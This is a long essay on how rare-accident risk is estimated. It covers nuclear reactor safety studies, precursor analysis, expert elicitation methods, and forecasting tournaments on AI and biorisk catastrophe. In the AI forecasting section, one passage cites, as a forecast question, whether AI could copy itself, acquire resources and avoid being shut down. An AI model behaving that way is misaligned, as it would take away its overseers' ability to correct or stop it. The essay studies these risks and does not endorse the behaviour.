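In 1975, American nuclear engineers had a clean safety record, but it was too short to be reassuring. The accident they feared most was a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats until it melts, because only that could release a large amount of radioactivity. According to the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published that year by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, commercial reactors of the types then in use had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The rule of three therefore gave an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance of a core melt per reactor-year. The NRC expected about 100 reactors to be running by 1980, so the upper bound for that year was 1.5 expected core melts, or a 78% chance of at least one.

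Waiting for more data was impractical, because those 100 reactors would have had to run for 600 years without a core melt to bring the bound down to 1 in 20,000.

Earlier attempts to get around this had gone badly. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, hired a contractor to estimate the risk from the little operating data available. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the contractor concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two a year. A second estimate, based on a mixture of judgement, failure data and system diagrams, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per reactor-year. The commission's staff considered both estimates useless, and neither was published, according to the same paper.

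### Two generators and a shared fault

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) breaks a rare accident into failures common enough to measure. Its usual result for a reactor is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number, per reactor-year, of accidents that badly damage the fuel.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive fragments in its fuel keep decaying. Pumps have to circulate water to cool the fuel, and most of them need electricity. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid 0.1 times a year and has two diesel generators, either of which could run the pumps. Each generator fails 5% of the time.

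An *event tree* starts from the loss of power and works forwards. It branches at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. If the generators fail independently, the path on which both fail has a frequency of

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025

or 2.5 in 10,000 a year.

A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its causes, and here it would supply the 5%. A generator is unavailable if it doesn't start (say 3%), stops while running (1.5%), or is out of service for maintenance (0.5%). Engineers can measure a 5% failure rate with a few hundred test starts, whereas measuring a rate of 2.5 in 10,000 a year directly would take thousands of years.

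Multiplying the probabilities is the weak step, because it is valid only if the failures are independent. A *common-cause failure* disables several parts at once. Examples are a flood, a bad delivery of fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both generators. If a tenth of each generator's failures disable both, the chance of losing both that way is 0.5%. Each generator's remaining 4.5% chance of failure is independent, so those failures coincide 0.2% of the time. The total is 0.7%, which raises the frequency of losing all power to about 7 in 10,000 a year.

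Common causes also change what an extra generator is worth.

| Generators | Total power losses per 10,000 years, if failures are independent | If a tenth of failures strike every generator at once |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Three | 0.13 | 5.1 |
| Four | 0.006 | 5.0 |

An analyst who assumes that backup generators fail independently can make a plant look as safe as she likes by adding more of them. But if one cause can disable them all, a third generator helps only a little and a fourth hardly at all.

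Losing all power does not always melt the core. The crew may restore power in time, or cool the fuel with a steam-driven pump. If both fail one time in ten, this path contributes 0.7 in 10,000 a year to the core damage frequency. The analyst estimates the frequency of every other path she can think of, then adds up the frequencies of those that end in damaged fuel.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

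The Reactor Safety Study applied this method to whole power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, give or take a factor of five. That is 300 times lower than the bound from the clean record, so almost all of the reassurance came from the model rather than from operating experience.

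Rasmussen's team also concluded that most core melts would kill nobody. In their executive summary, they put a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion and estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

The engineers admitted that they could not prove their list of accidents was complete. But they had good reason to think it nearly was, because a large release of radioactive material requires melted fuel, and fuel can melt in only a limited number of ways. They also warned against multiplying their figure by 1,000 to forecast the year 2000, because they expected later reactors to be safer.

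After two years of controversy, the NRC appointed a panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, agreed that a record without core melts gave "at best an upper bound" and that a theoretical calculation was necessary. They judged the logic of event trees and fault trees sound but objected to much of what Rasmussen's team had put into them.

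They were harshest about common causes. One calculation concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod fails to go in about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring ones all fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures affect all three, it is 1 time in a million. Rasmussen's team did not know which model was right, so they multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

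√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

or 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher.

They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had made from experience. Over 659 reactor-years in the United States and abroad, tests had found one emergency shutdown system that would not have worked, at a reactor in Germany. With monthly tests, such a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system is broken when a reactor needs it is therefore about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000, which is four to five times the figure in the study.

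Other errors made the risk look too high. The study gave operators no credit for improvising, although they had done so during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain only that the margin of error, a factor of five, was too small, partly because data on many parts were scarce and the study had applied results from two closely studied reactors to a fleet of 100 that differed from them. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

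Understating the uncertainty can also understate the risk. The expected number of core melts depends on the average probability, but the study reported medians. It used a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve whose average is higher than its median, and the gap between them grows with the uncertainty. If the median is 1 in 20,000 and the 90% range extends a factor of five either way, the average is about 1 in 12,000. If the range extends a factor of 25 either way, the average is about 1 in 3,000.

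The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel, went further and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

The NRC accepted the panel's findings in January 1979. Its chairman told Congress that it had withdrawn its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). But the NRC also supported wider use of PRA, especially for comparing accident paths. Staff who quoted the overall figures had to say that it is hard to be confident in an estimate far below what experience has established, which was similar to von Hippel's point.

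### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened and failed to close, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but very little radioactivity escaped.

American reactors of this kind had by then run for roughly 430 reactor-years. If the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time was only about 2%. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range, the chance was about 10%. The accident was therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, though one accident is not enough to tell by how much.

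The Three Mile Island accident improved the reputation of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error contributed much of the risk, and the accident involved all three. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not reflect that finding. Both major inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of PRA.

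Whether PRA had predicted the accident depends on what counts as predicting it. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, thought analysts could readily have predicted the sequence of failed systems. He accepted that they did not model well an operator who does the wrong thing, as opposed to one who fails to do the right thing. Minogue directed the NRC's research office, so he had some interest in defending the method, but his distinction is fair. A fault tree can easily include "the operator does not start the pump", but listing every wrong action a confused person might take is much harder.

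### Adding up the near misses

Lewis and colleagues had also recommended analysing *precursors*, events that completed part of the path to an accident. In 1979 the NRC started a programme to do this, using the reports that plants send it when something goes wrong. For each event, analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed.

Suppose the imaginary plant with two generators loses grid power and both generators start. There was a 0.7% chance that both would fail and a 10% chance that the last defences would then fail too, so this event counts as 0.0007 of a core damage accident. Suppose instead that inspectors find that both generators have been broken for a month. The chance of losing grid power in a month is about 0.8%, and the last defences still have a 10% chance of failing, so this event counts as 0.0008.

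Adding up these fractions and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the core damage frequency, even when no core damage has occurred. If 400 reactor-years contained one near miss with a 1 in 4 chance of core damage and ten with a 1 in 100 chance, the total would be 0.35 and the estimate about 0.9 per 1,000 reactor-years. The rule of three would give only an upper bound of 7.5 per 1,000.

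In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) estimated the rate of severe core damage accidents from events that could have led to one. They screened 19,400 reports covering 1969 to 1979, studied 529 closely and identified 169 of these precursors. Of the 169, 52 had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage, and about 38% of those 52 involved human error. Their total estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure.

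Three events contributed most of the estimate. Three Mile Island, which counted as a whole accident, supplied about half. The others were the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, when a worker dropped a light bulb into a control panel and caused a short circuit that cut power to many of the instruments. The estimate was fragile because it depended on so few events. William Cottrell, who headed the centre that did the work, asked in the preface whether anyone could say if an accident like Three Mile Island should be expected every four years or every hundred. He thought the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

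The arithmetic also has an upward bias. Suppose a type of event leads to core damage 10% of the time. Each such event should add 0.1 to the total on average. But the method counts it as 1 if the core is damaged and as 0.1 if it isn't, so the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly twice the correct value. Near misses that the screening overlooked bias the total downward, because they add nothing to it.

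The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reanalysed the most important events and concluded that the result was 30 times too high. It argued that operators cope better than the event trees assumed, which Browns Ferry supports. It also lowered its estimate to account for repairs made after the accidents. It added reactor-years up to 1982 but not the near misses from the added years, which lowers the estimated rate whether or not the plants are safer.

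The original team revised its range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000. Minogue compared this with the PRAs published by early 1983, which averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. He found the two consistent if he left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that repairs would prevent a recurrence. Leaving them out is a poor way to test PRA, because the test is meant to catch surprises of that size, although it may be a reasonable way to forecast whether those three accidents will recur.

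Minogue considered the programme's list of important events its most reliable product and its estimate of core damage frequency the least reliable. Results further along an event tree depend more on extrapolation. Even the failure rate for one backup water system was estimated from only eight events.

The NRC still runs the programme and published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A falling count is therefore weak evidence of falling risk, since one severe event can outweigh dozens of small ones. Hunter also noted 16 precursors involving failed diesel generators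 in three years, matching the highest number on record.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By 2011 the world's reactors had run long enough to give a rough check on the models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The most cautious modelled frequency it considers for water-cooled reactors, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, implies about one.

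The count ranges from three to five because Fukushima can be counted as one event or three. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Japanese plant off from the grid, the tsunami that followed flooded most of its generators, and three reactors melted down. The other two events are Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, though some people would leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design differed greatly from Western reactors. Over the 15,000 reactor-years used in the table, a rate of one event per 10,000 reactor-years would produce 1.5 events on average.

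| What to count | Events | Events per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima once, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1.3 | 44% |
| Fukushima once, with Chernobyl | 3 | 2.0 | 19% |
| Fukushima three times, without Chernobyl | 4 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Fukushima three times, with Chernobyl | 5 | 3.3 | 2% |

The first row fits the models well and the last almost refutes them, though both rest on the same facts. Fukushima can be counted as three accidents or as one, depending on the purpose. Three is correct for the average rate per reactor, because three reactors were lost. But one tsunami destroyed them all, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence, and the percentages in the last two rows exaggerate the case against the models.

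The count would also rise if it included smaller partial meltdowns, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. No official list settles which accidents to count. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) criticizes the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose severity scale is the standard one, for publishing no historical database of the events it rates. The paper ranks accidents by their cost in dollars instead.

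The number of reactor-years to count is as open to dispute as the number of events. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues mentioned about 2,000 reactor-years of naval experience but called its relevance questionable. Adding it to 300 commercial reactor-years without a core melt would have cut the upper bound from 1% to 0.13% per reactor-year. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) compared Rasmussen's figure with the records of American reactors, the world's reactors, and the world's and the US Navy's together, and concluded that it could not be an underestimate. That conclusion was overconfident, because even three events in 15,000 reactor-years is a rate four times as high as Rasmussen's.

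Here is how the estimates compare.

| Estimate | Core melts or severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Upper bound from the clean record in 1975 | 150 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 0.5 |
| Precursors of 1969–1979, first published range | 17 to 45 |
| The same, if the industry's factor of 30 is right | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Average of PRAs published by early 1983 | 3 |
| Precursors of 1980–1981, preliminary | 2.5 |
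| World record up to Fukushima | 2 to 5 |

The PRAs of the early 1980s did well by this comparison, but Rasmussen's estimate was too low by a factor of about four to ten. The first precursor estimate looks too high as a forecast, though real improvement after Three Mile Island may explain part of the difference. Reactors worldwide have probably run for another 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without a meltdown, which would lower the observed rate to about 1.4 to 2.4.

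None of this tests the much lower figures that manufacturers give for new designs. The French company Areva claimed a rate of one core damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. Supporting that figure would take 4.8 million reactor-years without such an accident, or more than 10,000 years with as many EPRs as there are reactors of all kinds today.

### How far separate teams disagree

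The results of a PRA depend on the analysts as well as the plant. In the 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy tested how closely separate teams would agree by having teams from several countries assess the same backup water system at Paluel, a French plant. Their answers differed by more than a factor of ten, and most of the gap closed only when everyone used the same fault tree and failure data. In a later exercise on operators' mistakes, estimates differed at least as widely.

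When teams agree because they used the same fault tree, their agreement shows that they could do the same arithmetic. It is not evidence that the tree is right, because any accident missing from the tree is also missing from every team's estimate.

Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study disagreed as widely. Lewis said on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that his panel had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk. Science Applications' *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Minarick and Kukielka, working for the same company, arrived at a figure at least 34 times higher than the study's. Much of the difference arose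 because they could count the Three Mile Island accident, but the industry's reanalysis of their work used largely the same events and still differed from it by a factor of 30.

In 1990 the NRC replaced the Reactor Safety Study with NUREG-1150, which assessed five plants and used structured expert judgement where data were lacking.

### What critics reject and what engineers keep

The most thorough case against relying on the totals is *Empires built on sand* (2020), by the sociologist John Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana. They start by asking why anyone trusts engineers' figures. Part of their answer is that people can see engineering work. Bridges stay up and phones connect, so a wrong claim soon comes to light. People extend that trust to claims about reactors, but experience cannot check those claims in the same way, because there are few reactors, their designs vary, and confirming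 the claimed accident rates would take thousands of years.

They also argue that governments act on the figures as if they were established facts. The NRC treats an accident on Fukushima's scale as "hypothetical", and evacuation plans cover only smaller releases. When such an accident happens, officials call it unrepresentative. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* says nuclear power's political credibility "escaped" from Fukushima as it had from earlier accidents. American regulators approved new reactors within about a year of the accident.

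There are so many bridges that engineers find out how often they are wrong to declare one safe. Downer and Ramana say reactors lack this check, which answers defenders who might reply that reactors aren't special because some engineer had declared every collapsed bridge safe too. Their argument is weaker when they claim that accidents have been "orders-of-magnitude" more frequent than predicted in official assessments. That is true of figures like Areva's, if one applies them to older reactors, but not of 1 in 10,000 or the average of the PRAs published by 1983.

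Other critics object to particular inputs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, finds that assessments assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than experience shows. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points to the assumption that the events that start accidents are independent of the state of the plant's defences at the time. Such assumptions can fail, as they did at Fukushima, where the disaster that cut the plant off from the grid also flooded its generators.

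The best defence of PRA is that it finds faults engineers can fix. In one of the two reactors they studied, Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to core melt risk was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Engineers had dealt with it in the reactors concerned by the time Lewis and colleagues reported. That made those plants safer whether the true core melt rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

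The imaginary plant shows why engineers can use a model to identify the better repair even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Adding a third generator would cut the frequency of losing all power from 7.0 to 5.1 times per 10,000 years. Moving the two generators to separate buildings, with separate fuel and mechanics, might cut the share of failures that have a common cause from a tenth to a fiftieth, which would bring the frequency down to 3.4. If the grid fails three times as often as the engineers think, all three frequencies triple, but separating the generators is still the better choice.

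Some errors do change the ranking. If only 1% of failures had a common cause to begin with, the third generator would be the better purchase. If a model omits a danger, that danger is also missing from the ranking, so engineers who rely on the model may spend their money on other dangers instead.

The historian Thomas Wellock argues in *Safe Enough?* that gradual improvements in PRA made plants both safer and more efficient. *Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's history, questions whether a set of "shaky numbers" deserves so much credit. It is hard to tell how much PRA contributed, because training, equipment and regulation also changed after Three Mile Island.

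Finding a weak point helps only if someone fixes it. In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant's defences. The company was still studying the question when a tsunami hit the plant in 2011.

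## Asking experts for probabilities

Some branches of a reactor event tree have no failure data. For example, if melted fuel bursts through the bottom of the reactor vessel under high pressure, the number of people harmed depends largely on whether the containment building around the vessel holds. No one had tested this by deliberately melting a full-size power reactor. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper about the NRC's work in the 1980s, explains that many such events are too rare or too severe to settle by experiment, so the people who have studied them are the best source of information.

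Rasmussen's team had also relied on judgement, but informally, so when they couldn't choose between two figures, they took the geometric mean of the two. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. NUREG-1150, which replaced Rasmussen's study in 1990, was the first reactor risk assessment to use it throughout.

### How NUREG-1150 questioned its experts

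Critics of a 1987 draft of NUREG-1150 had objected to how its analysts chose and used experts. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, set out the principles of an improved method, which include choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting everything clearly. The final procedure went roughly like this:

1. The analysts picked questions that could change the estimated risk a lot and that existing data couldn't answer.
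2. They assembled a panel for each group of questions, with members from different kinds of organization.
3. Specialists in probability trained the panel. People who say they are 90% sure that a number lies in some range are usually wrong much more than 10% of the time, and practice questions make this obvious to them.
4. The experts split each question into parts, studied it for some weeks and met to compare their reasoning.
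5. An interviewer then took each expert's probabilities separately, so that nobody had to agree with the most senior person in the room.
6. The analysts averaged the answers, giving each expert equal weight.

Splitting a question lets people answer only the part they know about. One panel estimated the pressure inside the containment building, and another estimated how much pressure the building could take. If the first panel gives a 20% chance of a dangerous pressure and the second gives a 30% chance that the building would break at that pressure, the chance of a break is 6%. Two analysts who get different totals can also see which part they disagree about.

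Averaging gives a lot of influence to the most worried expert. If nine experts say 1 in 10,000 and the tenth says 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 900, which is 11 times the median. The average is the correct expected frequency if each expert is equally likely to be right, as equal weighting assumes.

*Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* counts the procedure among the study's major contributions, though the paper comes partly from a laboratory that worked on the study. The procedure was slow and expensive, and it had no step for checking which experts had good judgment.

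### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the 1980s that includes such a step. In his *classical model*, experts answer the real questions and about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

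These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Call these proportions *p*₁ to *p*₄, and call the proportions that actually occur over *N* questions *s*₁ to *s*₄. The analyst calculates

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by bad luck, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is her *calibration* score. It runs from 0 to 1, and as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains, it is the p-value for the hypothesis that her stated probabilities were accurate.

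An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model also measures *informativeness*. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers, the score is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

which rises as she squeezes more probability into less space. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how the two scores combine into weights. The basic rule is to multiply them, and to give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff.

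Suppose three experts answer ten questions about percentages, where any value from 0 to 100 is plausible. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three give 50 as their middle value for every question and differ only in their ranges. The cutoff is low enough to include all three experts.

| Expert | 5% and 95% values | True answers inside | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
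| Ana | 20 and 80 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 89% |
| Ben | 40 and 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 1% |
| Cara | 10 and 90 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 10% |

Ben is five times as informative as Ana, but his calibration is about 460 times worse. Calibration usually determines the weights because it can vary by factors of thousands, while informativeness rarely varies that much.

The analyst then asks about the containment building. Ana's answers imply a 2% chance that it breaks, Ben's 30% and Cara's 10%. Equal weights give 14%, while the performance weights give 3%.

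That 3% is almost entirely Ana's opinion, and the weights are based on ten questions. If two more of the true answers had fallen just outside her ranges, her weight would have dropped to 51% and the combined estimate would have risen to 7%. The weights may therefore measure luck rather than skill.

### Whether the weights help

The record of real elicitations suggests that experts' accuracy should be checked. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Equal weighting therefore gives most of the weight to experts whose ranges are statistically inaccurate.

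Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two ways of combining answers in the same 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32, but that test is too easy because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to score them. A proper test would compare the predictions for the real questions with what happened, but this is rarely possible because people usually ask experts about things that nobody can measure.

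Colson and Cooke used the next best test, which was to calculate weights from 80% of the calibration questions, grade the combined answers on the remaining 20%, and repeat this for every such split. Performance weights now did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in 26 or more studies about once in 1,000 times.

On unseen questions, the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with about 75% of their calibration score, but did better overall because they were about twice as informative. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, also found that performance weights lost some of their advantage on new questions but still beat equal weights.

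Cooke invented the method he was testing, but 26 out of 33 is respectable evidence that it works, at least where the calibration questions resemble the real ones. Someone estimating the spread of carp can be tested on other facts about fish in the Great Lakes, but equivalent questions for human extinction are much harder to identify.

### A 3% chance or a 0.38% chance

The most elaborate attempt to get probabilities of an AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 80 *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers. They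 could earn money for persuading others.

Nobody could check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize in 2022, so the organizers rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting what other participants would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The hope is that people trying to predict other careful forecasters will do their best to find the truth.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its later summary of the results on AI. A catastrophe here means the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.

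| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Individual estimates differed even more than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as good Bayesians would, but less so if people look for confirmation when nobody will ever be able to show they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated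 how worried everyone else was.

The format may be partly responsible. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. But a smaller follow-up with closer collaboration did no better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people worked together to understand their disagreement about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow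 the gap of 20 percentage points by about one point.

The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show which side is right either. If the danger is spread evenly to 2100, four years of survival are more than 99.8% likely whether the total risk of extinction is 3% or 0.38%. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after almost 9,000 years of survival at the same annual risk.

### Forecasts that have come due

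Scoring the participants on resolved questions, as Cooke's method would, seems a natural way to choose between them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how the participants did on them.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

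| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four events were far from independent, since all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. Treating them as a single event, with each group's average probability, favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

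Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts were a good deal more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

The tournament's most important result for catastrophic risk is that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Thirty-eight questions, many of them related, give a noisy measure of skill, so a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed. Even so, nobody can yet use the tournament's scores to argue that forecasters who worry more about long-term risk are more or less accurate than those who worry less.

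A weak link would be unsurprising, because the chance of extinction by AI is roughly the chance that AI becomes powerful enough, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Questions about test scores measure skill at estimating the first number. When the superforecasters assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction by AI rose more than fourfold, to 1%. That is only a third of the AI experts' figure, so much of the disagreement is about the second number, which nobody has a track record of estimating. The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions, so we can't learn much from the answers about which group is right.

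Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

The institute now collects forecasts every month instead of once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a three-year panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and the general public. Some of its questions have clear-cut answers. For example, in August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar award.

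The experts also forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, this time with 80% success instead of 50%. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than the experts did, roughly halving the gap between the two groups on that question. So the groups can converge when evidence arrives fast enough.

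Questions about harm would be more useful than questions about ability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that asked the same panel about a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, a smaller AI disaster, and losses from cybercrime. The smaller harms could give forecasters a track record of predicting harm within a few years. That record would be a guide to their forecasts of the large catastrophe only if it had the same causes as the smaller harms.

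### Forecasting a man-made epidemic

Biological weapons are a more promising subject, because people can test some of the steps between a language model and an epidemic. Analysts also use experts' estimates of such steps in models of AI misuse. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

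Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but a model did so in 2025. Their estimate of the risk given that ability may still be sound, because they could misjudge when a model would gain it without misjudging its effects. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back to about 0.4%.

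A later exercise tested forecasters on a question much closer to the danger, whether access to language models helps people do laboratory work. Active Site ran a randomized trial of this, and the institute collected predictions of the result. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a man-made outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together.

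Here a relevant experiment achieved what months of argument about extinction had not. But inferring the risk of an epidemic from the trial still requires judgement. The forecasters said that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory, an estimate that nobody can check without an outbreak.

### Who answers, what they have read and how the question is put

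In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading venues. They gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of 14.4%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

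Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Suppose a quarter of all AI researchers would give catastrophe a probability of at least 10%, and that they are twice as likely as other researchers to answer a survey about the future of AI. They would then make up 40% of the respondents. The bias could also run the other way if worried researchers are tired of such surveys, and we can't tell its direction from the answers alone.

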